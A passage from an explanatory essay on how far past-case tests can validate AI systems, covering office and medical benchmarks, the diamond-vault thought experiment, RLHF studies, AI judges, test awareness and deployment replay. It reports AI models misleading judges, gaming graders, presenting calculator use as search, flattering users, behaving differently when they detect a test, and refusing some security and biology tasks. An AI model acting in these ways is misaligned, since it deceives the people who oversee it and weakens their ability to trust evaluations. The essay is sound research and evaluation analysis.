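That makes the work 1.12 times as fast, not 90 times as fast. With the same review time and a win rate of 70.9%, the work would be about 1.75 times as fast. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, would have slowed the professional down.

GDPval's prompts give the model the full context for each task, including where to find the data in the files, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. An office worker often has to find these things out by reading old emails or asking a colleague. When Patwardhan and colleagues tried prompts that were 42% as long on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people.

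Complete prompts are reasonable because they separate the ability to do a defined job from the ability to find out what the job is. Some companies also write full briefs, for instance when they send work to an outside contractor. GDPval is a fairly close match for these companies, but not for those whose managers make vague requests.

The tests also give little information about any single occupation, because the 220 tasks include only five for each. By the formula for a run without errors, a model that did all five perfectly could still fail on up to 45% of similar tasks. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, which reduces the effect of inconsistent grading but adds no tasks.

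Other companies have since adapted the set. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models web access and a command line, and ranks them from blind comparisons using a rating system from chess. The ratings help a buyer choose between models, but they don't show how often a model's work is good enough to use.

### Harder office tests

Two test sets from 2026 restore the missing context. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Briefcase from projects that would take several weeks. The model has to find what it needs in thousands of files, including chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 2 November 2026, with tasks from 14 specialist companies. Under30CEO, a business site, describes a finance task about buying a snack company, in which the model has to search about 2,000 files.

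| Test set | Builder | Tasks | Best result found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | 220 with published scores | 70.9% win rate, December 2025 |
| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | 91 | All criteria met on 3% of tasks, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis and 14 partners | 206 | 12.0%, Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 |

According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the 3% score counts only tasks on which Claude Fable 5 met every criterion. Neither this score nor the 71% on the other test should be read as the share of office work that models do well. Under the strict rule behind the 3%, a model that independently meets each of 20 criteria 90% of the time would pass only 12% of tasks. But models also did poorly on individual criteria, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met even half of them.

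SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard puts Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. These models are no longer the newest. Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in late November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He notes that OpenAI's launch charts included a second version of GDPval that the company keeps internal, so outsiders can't check its tasks for faults.

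A test can be harder without being more representative. The landlord could build a test from only the 30 messages on which the repair program had disagreed with the managers. The program would score 0% on it instead of 97%, although neither the program nor the tenants had changed.

SemiAnalysis chose its tasks partly for difficulty and its fields for their value. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where advanced models pay off best, so basing a test on shares of GDP is a mistake. Their test covers chip design, trading and nine other fields, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This choice makes sense for following the progress of the best models, but an insurer learns very little from the 12% about whether a model can process its claims.

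Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Kan and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, and they used specialist partners to make sure the tasks were hard for the right reasons. They may be right, but OpenAI's audits found many faulty tasks among those that models kept failing, so tasks with a score of zero most need an outside check. The partners also have a financial interest in low scores. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that they sell training data to AI companies, which are more likely to buy it for fields where their models fail.

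Safety filters lowered some scores because certain models refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). Without these fields, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first, according to Tamindir. The refusals distort the result for a researcher who wants to know what the model can do, but a security company that would get the same refusals in its daily work should count them as failures.

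### Doctors' criteria for health conversations

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Most are invented, either by a language model or by doctors who were trying to make a model fail. The model under test writes the next reply. A group of 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for what a good reply to each conversation should do or avoid. Each criterion a reply meets adds or subtracts up to 10 points. If the criteria for a good reply add up to 20 points, a reply that earns 12 but loses 4 for a dangerous omission scores 8 out of 20, or 40%.

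Most of these criteria apply to only one conversation. For a smaller set, HealthBench Consensus, OpenAI used 34 criteria about especially important behaviour, such as sending a patient to emergency care when necessary. It applied each criterion only where several doctors agreed that it fitted, which left 3,671 conversations. This protects the test against one doctor's unusual opinions, but not against errors the doctors share.

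An AI model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI compared its verdicts with those of doctors on the consensus criteria. Agreement was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers get about 0.5. In five of the seven topics, GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors at least as well as the average doctor did. That is a good argument for using it in place of a single doctor, who would take far longer. The argument is weaker for the thousands of more specialised criteria, which the comparison didn't cover. Matching a typical doctor is also a limited achievement, because the doctors themselves split on 22.5% of cases, as Borgohain and Mariathas found.

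Each test conversation ends with the model's reply, so the test can't show whether a user would misunderstand the advice or leave out a symptom in the next message, as participants in the Oxford-led study did. The newer HealthBench Professional (2026) uses real chats with clinicians, so its inputs are closer to actual use, but a recorded chat can't show how the clinician would have replied to a different answer.

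### Thirty-two cases chosen to be hard

Almost all the evidence in HealthBench is text, whereas *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, most of which included X-rays of bones and joints. The systems, which included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were used through their public websites or apps, as a patient would use them. *ClinEdge* judged the answers against what had happened to the patient, such as what surgeons found when they operated. This is close to an outcome standard and far stronger than a vote on the images alone.

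The seven systems passed 47 of 224 attempts (21%). The best two, Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B, each passed 8 of the 32 cases. All seven failed on 11 cases (34%), and all missed the same second fracture in one hip image.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that a second opinion from another company's system is hardly independent. Their figures support a weaker claim. If each system had failed independently at the average rate of 79%, all seven would have failed together on 0.79⁷ = 19% of cases, or about 6 of the 32. They actually failed together on 11, which is more than chance would produce, but not overwhelmingly more. Two systems agreed on 74.4% of pass-or-fail verdicts, compared with 66.8% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.23. Some of that agreement could arise because some cases are harder than others, even if the systems make different mistakes on them.

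The 11 multiple-choice cases provide better evidence, since most systems picked the same wrong option on 9 of them. However, the team had taken several of the wrong options from answers the systems gave earlier, when they had no options to choose from, so the test included mistakes they were already prone to make. The shared errors look real, but they are probably less common than the ClinEdge results suggest.

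The graders also caught some correct answers that the systems had reached through errors. In one case, the team attached a misleading history to an X-ray. All seven systems chose the correct option, but the graders failed three for misreading the image. On an ordinary multiple-choice test, the score would have been 100% instead of 57%. The format also affected other results. Six patients appeared twice, once with options and once without, and in 16 of 42 comparisons a system passed one version and failed the other.

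Sharma and colleagues chose every case because it contained something they expected the systems to get wrong, such as an easily missed fracture. They warn that the failure rates "should never be read as everyday error rates". A hospital where nine patients in ten have simple fractures could see far fewer errors, or errors of a kind that these 32 cases don't include.

The set has no human comparison either. The paper says a surgical trainee should be able to handle the material, but no trainee took the test, so the 21% is as hard to interpret as MYCIN's early approval rate of 75%. One surgeon did the original grading, and the 19 other doctors then checked his grades, so they may have agreed with him more often than if they had graded independently. His team may also sell evaluations on the 28 unpublished cases, which gives it a commercial interest in a test that systems fail. The team plans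 to add a comparison with doctors in the next version.

Keeping those 28 cases out of the paper reduces the risk that AI systems will memorise them. Some risk remains because the team has already sent the images and questions, without the answers, to seven companies' public services.

### Which premises hold

| Premise | Software repairs | Office work | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past inputs resemble the future ones | Partly. The issues are real, but public and sometimes memorised | Partly. The work is real, but GDPval adds the context and GDPx selects for difficulty | Mostly open. The inputs are invented or unusually hard |
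| The judges are right | Open. Audits found many faulty tests | Partly. Graders agree on 71% of comparisons | Partly. ClinEdge uses real outcomes, HealthBench doctors' opinions |
| Agreement shows competence | Open. A model can remember a fix | Partly. Graders examine the whole document | Partly. ClinEdge also checks the reasoning |
| Answers don't alter later inputs | Open | Open | Open |
| The system behaves under test as in use | Open | Open | Open |

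In software, the fourth premise is easy to miss because one issue seems to have little to do with the next, but in deployment the model's tenth fix has to work with its previous nine. If half of those were clumsy fixes that a maintainer would have rejected, the code gradually becomes harder to repair, just as a car that keeps drifting gets less familiar views of the road. SWE-bench can't measure this because it starts every task with code that human developers have kept in order.

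In office work, a manager who receives a slightly wrong report asks for changes, but GDPval's graders assess only the first version.

On the last premise, ClinEdge removes one possible difference between test and use by testing the same products that the public can buy. None of these test sets can establish that a model would have given the same answers if it couldn't detect that someone was grading them.

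## Systems that predict the judges or recognise the test

Adding more past cases and experts would fix some of the faults in these test sets, but it wouldn't help if a system has learned to predict the experts' verdicts instead of the truth, or if it behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, sets out the problem of an AI predicting the experts. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. Its hypothetical example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what will happen there, and a part of it called the reporter answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is safe. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge from the vault's video.

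Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the AI has worked out about the vault. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond in view of the camera, both answer that it is gone. If the thief hacks the camera to keep showing a diamond, the direct translator still answers that it is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

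On a test set of 10,000 cases that the judges get right, both reporters score 100%. Adding another 90,000 such cases, or more judges watching the same video, wouldn't distinguish them. The results underdetermine which reporter is truthful, and the cases that would settle it are the ones the judges label wrongly. If a few of those cases got into the test set, the truthful reporter would lose marks for answering them correctly.

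The argument holds only if the system knows something its judges don't and developers can't reward what they can't check. It also assumes that the judges will sometimes be deceived or lack the knowledge to judge correctly in deployment, and that nothing else in the training favours the truthful reporter.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One of their examples is a system that learns to predict whether computer code works, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose the engineer labels all the training code correctly but would make mistakes on some subtler code. A training method that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems may then produce one that predicts the engineer's labels rather than whether the code works.

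A harsher result has also been proved for an engineer who makes mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system that does as well as possible in training predicts the engineer's judgements, because honest answers earn less reward. A system judged by a panel of experts who share an error is in the same position.

### Could something favour the truthful reporter?

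The theorem for a faultless engineer shows only that a dishonest system is possible, not how likely it is. A human simulator has to model the watcher as well as the vault, so the direct translator might be easier to learn, and training might favour it for that reason. But a rough model of what people notice in a video may be easy to learn, and translation may be hard. ARC describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The theorem doesn't settle which reporter is easier to learn, because it covers only training methods that don't favour either one.

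Another answer is to give the judges better instruments. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. A second camera in the vault would have exposed the thief. Better instruments are worth having, but they only reduce the number of cases in which the reporters differ, because there will still be facts that nobody can observe.

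ARC's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is actually happening. If a real diamond and a faked picture of one produce identical video, a human simulator must give the same answer for both, while a direct translator can give different answers. But a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with an irrelevant hidden detail, such as the temperature of the vault, without telling the truth about the diamond.

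Researchers have also tried to bypass the reporter and read the answer from inside the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews encouraging evidence. Models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found patterns in their internal activity that track the truth. But *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) raises the possibility that a model represents what a truthful character knows only when it is playing that character. If so, there would be no truthful answer to read while the model was misleading someone.

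*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a different method, in which developers train a model under a range of weaker and stronger oversight, then ask it in deployment for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the method relies on the model extrapolating correctly from the oversight it was trained under.

### Training for approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the language model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters overlook a kind of mistake, it probably won't lower the predicted ratings either.

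In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story answers, they tried two rating models, one trained on general chat preferences and one built for the task. They rewarded the programming model for passing only the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

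Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more money for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
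| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings and fell by 1.8 points with general preferences. In the second row, the judges did worse than chance. The trained story model invented plausible statistics and quotations. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which its faulty programs often passed.

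Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code behind these numbers for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the experiment had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable during training. The rating model saw none of the story. They repeated the training with general preferences, using full stories, a newer model and written reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study, so it remains unknown whether people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers more readily.

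The two results are compatible. The original rating model couldn't check answers, so it could reward only persuasive arguments. Once the rating model and the story model could both read the full story, accuracy was rewarded. The change of model also mattered, because accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell during training when Fluri and colleagues went back to the shortened stories. Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does, though they illustrate what can happen when a judge lacks the evidence.

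Approval has also gone wrong in a released product. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. A detector of this kind had scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. Those models may have had no internal representation that their programs were faulty, which would have left the detector nothing to find.

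### When the judge is a model

Clinicians can't read every note a medical AI writes, so developers validate an AI judge against a few experts and use it to grade the rest, as OpenAI did with HealthBench. The judge's mistakes do limited damage when its scores are only used for measurement, but they become part of the system when a team uses those scores to choose or train it.

Suppose an AI judge agrees with clinicians on 95 of 100 medical notes, and the five it gets wrong all omit an instruction to seek emergency care. The team then uses the judge to choose between two prompts, one that drops the instruction from 5% of notes and one that drops it from 20% but produces slightly smoother prose. The judge can't detect the omission, so it picks the prompt with the smoother prose. That choice shifts the judge's own inputs, and its agreement with clinicians falls to about 80%, while the validation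 report still lists 95%.

This blind spot occurs in practice. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a test in which eight judge designs were only a little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a missing fact, although they were good at detecting added or altered facts. Instructing the judges to check for completeness didn't fix the problem, but checking every fact in the transcript against the note helped somewhat. In a separate evaluation of a children's medicine system, AI judges with a pass-or-fail prompt passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

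Even a good judge can select bad answers if the search is long enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question, each with a quality figure that measures its true acceptability on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
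| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but flattering to the judge | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the model's ordinary answers, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.88 with quality, which would look excellent in a validation report. An answer drawn at random has an average quality of 0.74. If a team draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average quality rises to 0.84. With 100 draws, there is an 87% chance that at least one is the bad answer, which then gets the highest score, and average quality falls to 0.47. The judge's average score rises at each step, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64, so a team that watches only the score would think quality was steadily improving.

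Recent medical studies have found a similar split after real training. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes one in which judges using a rubric (a list of criteria) preferred a model trained on rubric scores, while judges without a rubric rated its answers as less factually correct. In another study, a model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and regain the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by doctors' criteria not used in training. Neither study measured harm to patients, and much of this evidence comes from preprints.

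Changing the prompt can have the same effect without any training. One prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to the judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of cases when it thinks the user is real and in 1% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises nearly every test case but mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, it will break the rule about 1% of the time in the test and 3.85% of the time in deployment. If it breaks the rule in 4% of cases whatever it believes, recognising the test doesn't bias the estimate.

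It is fairly easy to measure whether a model recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's conversations from several sources and asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested for alignment, or more broadly about how someone might be monitoring or grading it.

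| Source of the conversation | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoned about an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating to gain reward | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

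The copies mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The table shows that a model can identify a test when asked, even if it doesn't mention the test in its own reasoning. That reasoning may be incomplete, so the figures in the last two columns could be too low.

Earlier measurements also suggest that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reasoned about grading in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of a single training run. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using only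 the internal activity of Llama 3.3, so a model may detect the difference without mentioning it in its output.

Evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is harder to obtain. A model might behave better in the cases it recognises because those cases are easier. Researchers can address this by keeping the case the same and suppressing the recognition. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write its code in a particular style only during tests. Researchers could then make it act as if it were deployed by adjusting its internal activity. This shows that the method can work on a model with a known habit, but finding an unknown habit is harder.

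Apollo Research couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

### Replaying past conversations

Past inputs can make a test harder to recognise because real users wrote them. OpenAI had already used prompts from past conversations, but it chose ones that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. In newer work, Williams and colleagues draw past conversations at random.

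They remove information that identifies the user and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply. An AI judge then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. After release, the same judge grades real conversations, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, and almost the same share of the real conversations.

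The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), they were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. Where a rate changed by at least half and both methods made a prediction, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

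The replay did less well against a very simple baseline, the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they saw the results. The replay was closer than the baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on their overall measure. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, which matter most to someone deciding about a release.

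The forecast was worst for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can reduce. Even so, a replay of the earlier GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

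Conversations that use tools are difficult to replay because a website or a folder of files may have changed since the original conversation. In a further experiment with coding agents, another AI model imitated the tools' responses. When this model had the original session, the old code and records of past responses, a detector could no longer distinguish the imitation from a real session. Outsiders can replay public chat collections, although forecasts from these were less accurate than those from OpenAI's private data.

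The forecast and the later check both depend on the same AI judge, so misbehaviour it overlooks is missing from both numbers. The replay also covers only one reply, which makes it an open-loop test. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Even a sample this large can miss rare events. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. By the formula for a run without errors, a sample of that size with no disasters would still be consistent with up to about 300 in 100 million conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its present method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

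Even a large sample of past inputs won't include new uses, like the landlord's heat pumps, so a replay would give little warning about the first model that can send emails for its users. People may also bring harder problems to a more capable model. Replay is therefore most informative when the new model resembles the old one and people use it in the same way.

### Checking answers that nobody can judge

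Testers can sometimes detect mistakes without knowing the right answers. In a consistency check, they ask a system pairs of related questions and count how often its answers contradict each other.

Take the system that predicts whether code works, and suppose the programs are too complicated for any engineer to judge. The engineer still knows that renaming the variables throughout a program doesn't affect whether it works. The tester gives the system 500 programs, each in its original form and in a renamed copy, and gets different verdicts on 60 of the pairs. One verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 60 of the 1,000 verdicts, or 6%, are wrong. In general, if a share *c* of the pairs conflict, then

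$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{c}{2}$$

The check gives no upper limit on the system's errors, because the system could be wrong about both copies in any of the other 440 pairs. For example, a system that always answers "correct" would never contradict itself.

The check is more useful if the tester chooses changes that would sway a human judge without affecting the right answer. For example, a program can look more trustworthy with clear variable names than with meaningless ones, whether or not it is correct. A system that has learned to predict the engineer's verdict may change its own when the names change, which would expose it. But if the program has a fault that the engineer would miss whatever the names, the system will approve both versions of the program and pass the check.

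## What evidence should be added before approval

Running the program on real work for a month would probably expose the fault that the engineer overlooked. Most of the evidence missing from a past-case test can be gathered in a similar way, by waiting or paying to find out what happened. The MYCIN team had planned to gather such evidence in the later of its nine stages, but the project ended before then.

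### Evidence for each premise

| Premise | Evidence that tests it | Main cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past inputs resemble the future ones | Later data, data from other sites, silent running | New labels and months of waiting | Changes that come after the test |
| The majority is right | An outcome standard for a random sample of cases | Biopsies, plumbers' visits, follow-up calls | Questions that no later event answers |
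| Agreement with the experts shows competence | Outcomes on cases without the usual clues | Careful choice of cases | Clues that nobody thought of |
| The system's answers do not alter what it meets next | Closed-loop tests and trials with users | Staff, time and sometimes risk | Rare or slow harms |
| The system behaves under test as it does in use | Staged release with random review | Experts' time for as long as the system runs | Very rare failures |

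An outcome standard is often affordable for a sample even when it would be impractical for every case. The landlord can send a plumber to check 200 randomly chosen messages, regardless of how the managers labelled them. At £80 a visit, this costs £16,000. If the majority label is wrong on 10 of them, the panel's error *M* is about 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 9%.

Later data are easier to collect. The landlord can freeze the program in March and test it on messages from April to June, which no developer can have used. Testing it on messages from another landlord's tenants would also show whether it has only learned how one firm's tenants write.

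In silent running, the system answers live inputs but nobody acts on its answers. The mix of inputs is current and they arrive through the real computer connections, so the landlord's program would receive messages about the heat pumps straight away. A language model also has little chance of recognising the test if engineers connect it exactly as they would in deployment. But the tenants still get the managers' decisions, so the program never receives the second, angrier message that a tenant might send if its answer had delayed their request. Silent running also doesn't show whether staff would notice or believe the program's answers.

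A trial with users can answer that without putting anyone at risk. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after reading the model's comments. A physician then examined the patient again and gave the treatment, so neither plan affected the patient. Afterwards the physician compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians graded some of the written notes, and the researchers offered suitable patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

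The academics preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, yet their treatment matched the laboratory results no better than before. They dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative and added tests for the other two conditions that came back negative. Abaluck and colleagues explain that someone who reads only the record can check whether it is consistent, but can't allow for what the health worker missed or left out. The design requires two consultations per patient, and it can't show whether the model helps anyone recover, since the physician treated everybody.

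A staged release lets the system act, at first on a small share of cases. The landlord might start with one estate of 500 flats and write down beforehand what would make it switch the program off. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends fixing such criteria in advance and applying them even if an AI judge's scores are rising. Otherwise the people who chose the program will decide how many failures are acceptable after the first ones have occurred.

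### Random review of live cases

In random review, experts check a random sample of live cases, including cases where the system and the panel agree, because both may be wrong.

If reviewers check 300 random live cases from January to March and find no errors, then by the 3/*n* bound the error rate for those months was below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This holds however much the live cases differ from the test set, because the sample comes from the live cases. Random review also works on a system that behaves well only when it detects a test, provided the reviewers draw the sample after the system has answered, because the system then can't predict which answers they will check.

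The bound doesn't cover errors made in April. Suppose an update on 1 April raises the error rate to 4% and the experts go on checking 25 cases a week. They have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong in the first week. The chance that they still have found nothing after four weeks and 100 cases is below 2%, but by then a program that sorts 800 messages a week has made about 128 mistakes.

The landlord also needs a rule for when to withdraw the program. One error in 100 cases is weak evidence, since a program with a tolerable error rate of 0.5% makes at least one in 39% of such samples. A rule of withdrawing the program after two errors in 100 cases catches the program with a 4% error rate 91% of the time and wrongly withdraws the one with a 0.5% error rate 9% of the time.

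All this assumes that reviewers recognise an error when they see one. If they catch only a share *s* of errors, whatever the kind of case, the bound becomes

$$e_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

If reviewers recognise only half of the errors (*s* = 0.5), 300 clean cases put the error rate below 2% instead of 1%. If no reviewer would recognise a particular kind of error, a clean sample puts no limit on how often it occurs. Reviewers should also form their own opinion before they see the system's. In a mammography study cited in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

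Checking only disagreements saves money, but it gives only a minimum for the program's error rate. Suppose the program and a manager both sort 10,000 live messages and disagree on 300. Plumbers visit all 300 and find that the program was wrong on 200. The program's error rate is therefore at least 2%, but the 9,700 messages on which the two agreed could contain no errors or thousands.

Another 300 visits, for messages chosen at random from the 9,700 agreements, would help estimate how often the program was wrong on those messages. If the plumbers find no errors, the program made at most about 97 mistakes on the 9,700, and its overall error rate is below about 3%. If they find 15, the best estimate is 485 further mistakes and an overall error rate of nearly 7%.

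A hospital could make the same mistake with a system that selects its own cases for review. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a small diagnostic model that also scores whether it has gathered enough evidence for a diagnosis. The half of cases with the highest scores skip review. On 551 acute cases, the model was right 84% of the time overall and 98.9% of the time in the half that skipped review, which contained only 3 of its 88 mistakes.

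This looks like a good use of clinicians' time, and the method sensibly lets cases skip review only if the lower confidence bound on accuracy in a local sample reaches 95%. When Qiu and colleagues tried records with missing scans, the method sent every case to a clinician. But the certificate describes only the local sample, so a hospital that afterwards reviewed only the low-scoring half wouldn't learn that accuracy had fallen on the other half. Running the model repeatedly might not reveal the decline either, since it can produce the same wrong diagnosis each time.

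### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, and its research partners have taken one tool, AI Consult, through most of these steps. It reads the patient's record and comments on the clinician's decisions. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for a year.

Penda began with a random review. In 2024 its own quality team read 100 random cases from the first version of the tool. One had too little documentation to assess, and the team found no unsafe advice in the other 99. By the 3/*n* formula, unsafe advice should have appeared in fewer than 3% of cases. But for Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Clinicians'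 final notes contained 67 of the 115. (In 118 other encounters, the clinician's first notes had contained a risk that was gone from the final ones.)

If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of 99 clean cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The tool or the way clinicians used it may have changed between the two reviews. Perhaps more likely, the two groups of reviewers defined harm differently.

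Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background of every visit, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned half its clinicians to get the tool and ran it silently for the others, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in it.

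Live use exposed problems that earlier testing had missed, as it had in the Thai eye clinics. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and clinicians ignored its alerts. At first, those who could see the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as those who couldn't. After Penda fixed the software and coached its staff, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

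To measure quality, 108 physicians read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (about 29% of visits, compared with 35% without it), and treatment errors were 13% less common (about 49%, compared with 57%). However, these ratings are not very reliable, because physicians who read the same notes showed low agreement on whether there was an error. Their kappas were only 0.22 to 0.29, not far above the 0.18 of MYCIN's judges.

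A review of alerts alone would have missed many errors. In the same ratings, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final verdict on the diagnosis was green, and errors in 33.6% of treatment plans with a green verdict. Errors were much more common with red verdicts (46.2% and 68.1%, respectively), so the alerts were informative.

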